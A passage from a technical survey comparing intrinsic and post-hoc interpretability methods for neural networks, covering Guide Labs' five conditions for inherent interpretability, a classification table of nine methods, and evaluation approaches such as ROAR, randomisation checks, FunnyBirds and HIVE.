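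Very few of the altered networks described so far would meet this criterion. The six-rule model for Alzheimer's disease does, because a doctor can calculate its scores by hand. Any design with a large convolutional or transformer backbone fails, whatever is built on top of it. The criterion is clear-cut, but it groups Steerling-8B with language models that have no concepts at all.

This line even splits the class of models usually called interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes that class as "far from homogeneous" and limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can still work through them.

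*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the model's decision function is already simple. If this is correct, post-hoc methods work reliably only on simple models, where they are least needed.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the developers of Steerling-8B, don't ask whether a model is interpretable in general. They define inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of attribution, such as the contribution of each concept to a logit, and to a set of interventions. Training or fine-tuning has to produce a model that meets five conditions:

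1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how an intervention will change the output.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for these interventions, so they don't put it in an unfamiliar state.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

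For agreement, the change in the logit that the explanation predicts, written with a hat, may differ from the observed change by at most a chosen tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta \ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le \xi$$

In the earlier example, removing "football" lowered the logit for "goal" by the 1.2 that the concept had contributed, so agreement was exact. The concepts accounted for 68% of that prediction, which meets a coverage threshold of 60% but not one of 80%.

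A model can meet the conditions for one question but not another. A concept bottleneck can show which concepts contributed to an output. A model trained on masked text can be used to test which words mattered, because its training included missing words. Guide Labs also wants users to be able to ask which training examples resemble an output. It only retrieves similar examples and doesn't claim that they caused the output, so there is no predicted change for the agreement condition to check.

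The conditions also help identify where an explanation fails. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" variable that secretly carries information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, which satisfies the first three conditions, but the description is incomplete, which violates the fourth. The retrofitted bottlenecks with random concepts also fail the fourth condition.

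B-cos networks have a different weakness. In the earlier example, the second input number has a contribution of zero, but setting that number to zero raises the unit's output by 1.2. The unit meets the nativeness condition but fails on agreement for this intervention unless the tolerance is at least 1.2. Causal necessity doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that the output change, not that the explanation predict the size of the change.

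Whoever applies the definition chooses the tolerance, the coverage threshold and the interventions, so a developer could choose them to make its own model qualify. But these choices are visible, so others can dispute them. The definition does not make it easier to check whether a description is accurate.

Where the line falls also depends on who reads the description. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines interpretability for a user who can only use statements in a fixed vocabulary. Merry and colleagues likewise treat every explanation as specific to an audience, a language and a purpose. For example, a neurologist may understand a rule about amyloid and the entorhinal cortex that is useless to the patient.

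### Methods outside both classes

Andreas Madsen, who co-wrote the 2021 survey and the later Guide Labs paper, was also the lead author of *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). The paper argues that the two classes have no agreed definitions and don't cover all the possibilities. It treats each class as a set of beliefs. Supporters of intrinsic designs believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while supporters of post-hoc methods believe that black boxes can be explained too, although it may be very difficult.

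The paper describes three further classes, none of which requires a special architecture. In the learn-to-faithfully-explain class, developers train a model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful for it. In early versions, one network selected the important parts of the input and another made the prediction from them. The selecting network often learned to reveal the label through its selection. For instance, it could select the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one.

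Developers train faithfulness-measurable models so that it is easy to measure how faithful an explanation is, for example by including inputs with missing words in the training. An algorithm can then search for the explanation with the best score. Madsen and colleagues call such models indirectly intrinsic. Guide Labs' later definition counts them as inherently interpretable for questions about the input.

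Self-explaining models produce both a prediction and an explanation of it, as chatbots do when asked for their reasons. Madsen and colleagues consider these models potentially dangerous because a black box generates the explanation and its training rewards what people find convincing, and they knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, describe a bridge between the two old classes, which the 2024 paper assigns to learn-to-faithfully-explain. They start with a finished image classifier and look for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when a plain colour covers the rest. Ordinary networks can react unpredictably to covered pixels, even irrelevant ones. Bhalla and colleagues therefore alternate between finding these masks and adjusting the network's weights to minimise

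$$\underbrace{\|f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{masked}})\|_1}_{\text{effect of covering pixels}}+\lambda\underbrace{\|f_{\text{old}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x)\|_1}_{\text{difference from the original}}$$

The architecture stays the same. On three image tasks, the retuned networks made the same prediction as the originals for at least 99.5% of images.

In one of these tasks, the researchers knew which pixels mattered because they had added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray. The original network relied on the patch so completely that its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. The overlap between the highlighted pixels and the patch was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the best of four gradient-based methods. Grad-CAM scored 0. On a handwritten-digit task, the gap was smaller, at 0.46 to 0.39.

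The explanations describe only the modified network, as with a retrofitted component. Suppose the original network changes its prediction when someone covers the sky behind a camel. Retuning removes this reaction, so the new explanation won't reveal it.

### Nine methods against the criteria

The next table applies the criteria, as worded, to nine methods. Timing is relative to when the original network finished training for its task. The last column lists, for each method, the condition in Guide Labs' definition that a critic could most reasonably doubt it meets.

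| Method | Timing | Reliance | Causal necessity | Whole model | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on an unchanged network | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Fails | Agreement |
| RETAIN | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Agreement |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Interpretation |
| B-cos network converted from a trained one | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Agreement |
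| Retrofitted bottleneck | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Interpretation |
| Retrofitted bottleneck with a residual | Post-hoc | Partly intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Coverage |
| Sparse autoencoder spliced into a model | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Fails | Agreement |
| Six-rule model for Alzheimer's disease | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Passes | None obvious |
| Bhalla and colleagues' retuned network | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Fails | Validity, for other ways of covering pixels |

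The criteria in the first four columns all give the same classification only for Grad-CAM, the retuned network and the six-rule model. The four methods that add a component to a finished network are post-hoc by timing but at least partly intrinsic by reliance and causal necessity. Surveys have most reason to disagree about these four methods, and further experiments on the models would not resolve the disagreement because the criteria concern different facts.

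The retuned network is also hard to classify. It counts as post-hoc under three criteria, as Grad-CAM does, even though its developers adjusted the model's weights for the sake of the explanation. Under Guide Labs' definition, it could count as inherently interpretable for questions about covered pixels.

### Two classes or several axes

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a practical case for two classes. It separates introspective explanations, which give the actual basis of a decision, from post-hoc rationalisations, which may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. Engineers correcting a fault and investigators assigning responsibility need to know which kind they have. Users may be unable to tell the difference, so a label would help.

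But these people need to know whether the explanation is faithful, so the label would have to depend on a test of faithfulness. A concept bottleneck that leaks is intrinsic by three of the criteria in the table and can still mislead an investigator. The same paper describes most current systems as post-hoc rationalisations "of varying degrees", which suggests more of a scale than two separate categories.

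Two classes are also convenient for an institution deciding whether to use a simple model from the start, as Rudin urges. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues expected both old classes to survive for uses like this. They do not object to choosing a model because it is intrinsically explainable, provided that whoever chooses it also measures how faithful its explanations are.

The alternative is to describe each method on several axes. *GFGE* (2026) notes that hybrids, such as concept-based models combined with post-hoc analysis, can have several valid labels. Calderon and Reichart already describe methods by what they explain, whether they cover one prediction or all of them, what access they need and how they present the result. Their table includes when the explanation forms as just one more property, but it has no column for whether the method altered the model, which is the most important fact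 about a retrofit.

Describing a model along several axes takes a few more words than calling it "post-hoc" or "intrinsic", but it gives readers details that neither label conveys. For the retrofitted bottleneck with a residual, a developer could write that the concept layer was added after training, the backbone stayed frozen, the residual supplies 16 points of the accuracy on CIFAR-100, and nobody has checked the concept names on the task's own images.

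The choice of definition matters most when intrinsic interpretability is a requirement. Suppose a hospital would buy only intrinsically interpretable models. If it counted only models designed to be interpretable before training, it would exclude a B-cos network converted from a trained one, even though the converted network's explanations did well in tests. If it required only that a model's output depend causally on the concepts in its explanation, without checking that the concepts match their names, it would accept a concept bottleneck model with random concepts.

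## What changing the model does to evaluation

A hospital that switches to a modified network must test the new model's accuracy and explanations. If it keeps the original and uses a modified copy only to explain it, the explanations are informative about the original only to the extent that the two models work alike.

### How far two models agree

Similar accuracy doesn't show that two models work alike. Suppose the original is right on 90% of cases in a yes/no task and the modified model on 88%. Out of 100 cases, they make 10 and 12 errors. If the modified model repeats all of the original's errors and adds two of its own, the models disagree on only 2 cases. If they never make the same error, they disagree on 22. For two accuracies *a* and *b* that add up to at least 1, the limits are

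$$a+b-1\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b|$$

Agreement could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 98%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.90 · 0.88 + 0.10 · 0.12 ≈ 80% of cases. An agreement of 82% is only slightly higher than their accuracies alone would produce.

High agreement can also hide disagreement on the cases that matter most. If 5 of 100 patients have a tumour and the models disagree on only those five, they still agree on 95% of patients. As with the fidelity of extracted rules, agreement also doesn't show that the models reach their answers for the same reasons.

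### What a fair report contains

Measuring how an alteration affects performance requires comparing the modified model with an original that has had the same amount of training. Suppose a developer converts a network with 90% accuracy, trains it further and gets 91%. If the original would have reached 92.5% with the same extra training, the conversion lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The same could be true of the converted B-cos networks that beat their originals. In their scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs made the fairer comparison by training models with and without the concept module at matched compute.

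A fair report would give:

- the accuracy of the original and the modified model on the same new data, including any group of cases where errors are costly
- the share of cases on which the two agree, next to the share that their accuracies alone would lead us to expect
- the accuracy of an unmodified control, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation
- the results of faithfulness tests on the model that people will use, with the settings of those tests

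The settings belong in the report because they can change the result. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that developers can adjust them, deliberately or not, until a method looks good. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, examined 15 surveys and found eleven measurable criteria, but no threshold for an acceptable result. Without an agreed threshold, researchers can show that one method does better than another, but not that either is good enough.

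### Why erasure tests mislead

An erasure test has to replace the removed part of an image with something, such as the average colour, and most networks were not trained on photographs altered this way.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A network trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for intact photographs. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

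An erasure test that compares an original model with a modified one needs a random baseline for each, because the two may react differently to missing words. Suppose that masking the words an explanation highlights lowers the predicted probability by 60 points in the original model and by 50 in the modified one, while masking random words lowers it by 40 and 10 points respectively. The highlighted words then add only 20 points to the drop in the original model but 40 in the modified one, so the modified model's explanation seems more faithful despite the smaller total drop.

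### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to let networks get used to the gaps. Their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the pixels it ranks highest, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the changed images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the changed test images. A larger drop suggests a better explanation.

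The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, removing even the useless inputs quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs were removed.

On three photo datasets, three common gradient-based methods did worse under ROAR than random pixel removal. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random removal.

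However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained networks are not the network that produced the explanations. Suppose every bird of one species has a red beak and red wings, and the original network relies only on the beak. An explanation that highlights the beak is correct. But after ROAR removes the beaks, a new network can learn to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct explanation scores poorly. For a retrofitted model, the retrained network is a third network, in addition to the original and the modified one.

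ROAR also favors some shapes of removed region over others. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from bird photographs without using any explanation. When they chose the pixels at random, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28.2%. Neither choice reflects anything about a model, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave its outline visible.

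They then blurred the maps of several explanation methods. Blurring uses nothing but the map, so it can't add information about the model. If *A* is the map, *Ã* the blurred map, *X* the image and *Z* the choice of model and explanation method, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\ \le\ I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. This probably matters for built-in explanations too. ProtoPNet's patches are compact blocks, and a test that favours blocks could rank them above scattered pixels, however faithful either of them is.

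### Training the model for missing inputs

A developer can instead train the model they plan to deploy so that it handles missing inputs. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. During fine-tuning, they left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of the words in each of the others, anywhere from none to all. Average accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets did not fall, but training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on an artificial reading task.

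On fully masked texts, the ordinary models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The specially trained models did about as well as that program, which is all that can be expected when only the length of the text is left. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. In the specially trained models, the activations on test texts were almost always similar to those on validation texts. Although this check can find problems, passing it doesn't prove that there are none.

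They then masked the words that an explanation ranked highest, a few at a time, and computed the explanation again after each step. The second computation matters because if a review contains both "great" and "superb", either word may seem unimportant until the other is gone. The score compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the explanation's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the accuracy on fully masked texts}}$$

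For instance, suppose accuracy is 80% with random masking, 65% with masking by the explanation, and 50% when the text is fully masked. The explanation then lowers accuracy by 15 points more than random masking does, which is half of the possible 30 points at that step. The table shows scores in percent for two of the tasks.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Questions about artificial stories |
|---|---|---|
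| Size of the gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, unsigned | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed methods separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it. They can score above 100% because removing only the supporting words pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which harms the prediction more than masking everything does. The negative score means this method did worse than random on film reviews.

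Masking methods probably did well because the models had learned to handle masks. The last row is less impressive than it looks, since the search optimises the quantity the score measures. Madsen and colleagues couldn't show that their training made explanations more faithful, because the test isn't valid for a model without that training.

The method keeps the architecture the same but still modifies the model, and Madsen and colleagues insist that the model measured be the one deployed. The method suits altered networks, which need further training anyway. A developer who retrofits an attention layer could include masked texts in that training and then compare the attention weights with other explanations on the same model.

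### Randomisation checks

Another kind of test assumes that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, either in one layer after another until all were random or in a single layer while the rest stayed trained, and compared the heat maps before and after. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A program that only traces the edges in a picture would produce the same map for any network. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

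According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that guided backpropagation, known for its sharp and convincing pictures, is largely independent of the model. The tests still catch failures, such as one in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), where one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were given random weights.

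Whether guided backpropagation gives different maps for a trained network and a random one depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In ordinary photographs with one main object, the maps for both networks may show that object.

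Researchers have run the same check on built-in explanations. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from parts of the image and pairs of parts. When random class prototypes replaced the original ones, the rank correlation between the old and new contributions was zero, and accuracy on birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which alters a transformer so that users can read it patch by patch, also reports low rank correlations after randomisation.

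These results are reassuring but nearly guaranteed. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, the contributions add up to the score with an error of at most 0.000015, so if random prototypes change the score, the contributions must change too. The check can catch a programming error or a display that no longer matches the calculation, such as an enlarged similarity map. It can't show that a patch contains the right evidence or that a concept is named correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

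A more informative test of a built-in component is to randomise it and then retrain whatever comes after it. If accuracy recovers, as it did with random concepts, the model's good performance was not evidence that the component's labels meant anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends checking any interpretability finding by running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For linear probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. The paper adds that passing it is only a minimal requirement.

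*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that researchers have reported the shuffled-label test only for methods that score input features, but that it would work for any type of explanation whose similarity can be measured. For a concept bottleneck, one could compare the final classifier's weights after training on the true labels with its weights after training on shuffled ones.

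### FunnyBirds: built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same images

Comparing different kinds of explanation is easier when we know which parts of an image matter to the model. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,500 images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can redraw any bird without one of these parts, leaving no grey hole where the part was. The networks were also trained on incomplete birds, so the redrawn images resemble their training data.

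Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method from 0 to 1 on three qualities. Completeness measures whether the explanation identifies the parts that the prediction depends on and leaves out the rest. Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the effect of removing each one. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

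| Network and explanation | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, built-in | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
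| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |

BagNet, which did best, scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heat map describes it well. ProtoPNet's explanations are also built in, but it did worst of the methods in the table. The gap between the B-cos network and the best post-hoc method on ResNet-50 was only 0.01. Retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 changed its average by almost as much (0.008), and Grad-CAM's average differed by 0.17 between two ordinary networks. Attention rollout gets a zero for contrastivity because it can't produce a separate map for each class, which lowers its average.

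The correctness score is easy to misread because 0.5 stands for no correlation. With ρ as the average rank correlation, it is

$$\text{correctness}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

ProtoPNet's 0.24 therefore means a correlation of −0.52. Removing the parts it presented as most important tended to matter least. The correlation was 0.52 for BagNet and 0.38 for the B-cos network, so even the better explanations ranked the parts only moderately well.

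Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matches. Only 510 of the highlighted patches shared a body part with their prototype, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. These results agree with what other researchers found on real photographs.

The B-cos network made more errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 and relied more on irrelevant objects. Removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's score for the species by 5% or more in 13% of cases, which almost never happened with the ordinary network. The new architecture made the network easier to explain, but it also changed how the network classified images.

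Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different kinds of explanation, because someone has to decide how to convert a prototype or a heat map into a score for each part. The benchmark's birds are also much simpler than real ones. But the benchmark tests every explanation in the same way, on the model it describes, which is rare in this field.

### HIVE: what users can do with the explanations

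The FunnyBirds tests involve no users. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from Grad-CAM and three built-in designs with 950 people, 50 in each of 19 studies. The studies used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows percentages for the bird photographs.

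| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Right species chosen, model correct | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Right species chosen, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, and neither class of method did better overall. Löfström and colleagues recommend judging explanations by "appropriate trust", which means that users can tell correct predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. By that standard, ProtoPNet and BagNet did best in the first task, with gaps of about 20 and 18 points between correct and wrong predictions, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM. In the second task, participants using Grad-CAM did best when the model was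 right but were close to guessing when it was wrong.

BagNet's result shows that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. The model predicts the species whose heat map contains the most evidence, so a participant who could read the maps perfectly would always know its answer. Yet when the model was right, participants identified its answer only 50.4% of the time, probably because the four maps looked too similar. ProtoTree's problem was that its similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's own judgements of similarity.

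Participants nevertheless said they would give up explanations only for a model that was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. Many altered networks lose less accuracy than that. But the question was hypothetical, and the explanations had often misled the participants.

The participants were not bird experts, and each method had its own simplified display. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores of prototype networks and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. It also considers the fine-grained ratings unreliable because people differ widely in how they put numbers on vague ideas.

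A newer test checks how much of a model an explanation captures, without asking people to rate it. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) gives a 200-word description of a model to a separate programming session, which has to write a new model from it without training on the task's data. On language tasks, the rebuilt models were about 1.4 points less accurate than the originals on hidden examples. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for models rebuilt without a description, so the description carried information about the particular model. The correlation of 0.74 also shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can make quite different predictions.

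### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

Suppose that in some collection of photographs, every bird with a red beak also has red wings. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the beak is red and *x*₂ be 1 if the wings are red. Three models compute the logits

$$4x_1-2,\qquad 4x_2-2,\qquad 2x_1+2x_2-2$$

For every bird in the collection, all three models give 2 or all three give −2. They differ only on a bird with a red beak and grey wings, for which the logits are 2, −2 and 0. The first model relies on the beak, the second on the wings and the third on both, so faithful explanations of the three conflict even though each is correct. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

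Neural networks have far more room for such differences. Seth and Sankarapu cite research showing that explanations can change with the training algorithm, the step size, the data split and the random starting weights. The adversarial attention networks are an extreme case, since their developers trained them to produce different attention from the original while matching its predictions. But retraining a network after adding a component can also produce another of the many solutions that fit the data. The retrained network's explanation may then contradict a faithful explanation of the original, even if the developer made no mistake.

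Users who want to learn about the world also need evidence from outside the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither measures whether the model produces its answers by the same process that produces the outcomes in nature. In the bird example, settling whether beaks or wings define the species would take a bird with only one of the two features, or other outside evidence, however good the explanations were. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Madsen and colleagues (2024) similarly consider drug discovery a suitable use because laboratory experiments can check what the explanation suggests.

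A fixed concept layer removes some of these conflicts. If two developers use the same concepts, their explanations at least share a vocabulary. With independent training, the final classifier is trained without the backbone, so two different backbones can share one classifier. If they do, any conflict must come from different estimates of the concepts, which a person can check against the photograph. The classifiers in Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained bird models gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts, which fits this account.

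But concepts can be redundant too. If "red beak" and "red wings" always occur together, the classifier can still divide a total weight of 4 between them in any way. A penalty on the squared weights makes them equal, because 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 0², but a penalty on the absolute weights doesn't, because 2 + 2 equals 4 + 0. Developers who all use the squared penalty therefore get explanations that agree, but only because they chose the same penalty, since every division fits the data equally well.

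A shared layer can also hide a difference between networks. If one network detects wing colour from the wings and another infers it from the species, both display "black wings: yes" for an ordinary crow, but they would give different answers for a crow with white wings.

A retrofitted bottleneck can give opposite explanations for the same predictions. In the earlier example with arbitrary concepts, swapping the names "furry" and "striped" leaves every prediction unchanged, but stripes now count against the class and fur counts for it. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that concepts can be wrong in this way even if no information leaks through them. A fixed concept layer therefore makes explanations more consistent only if the concepts are correct on the task's own images, the final classifier uses nothing else, and the developers agree on how to divide weight among concepts that occur together.
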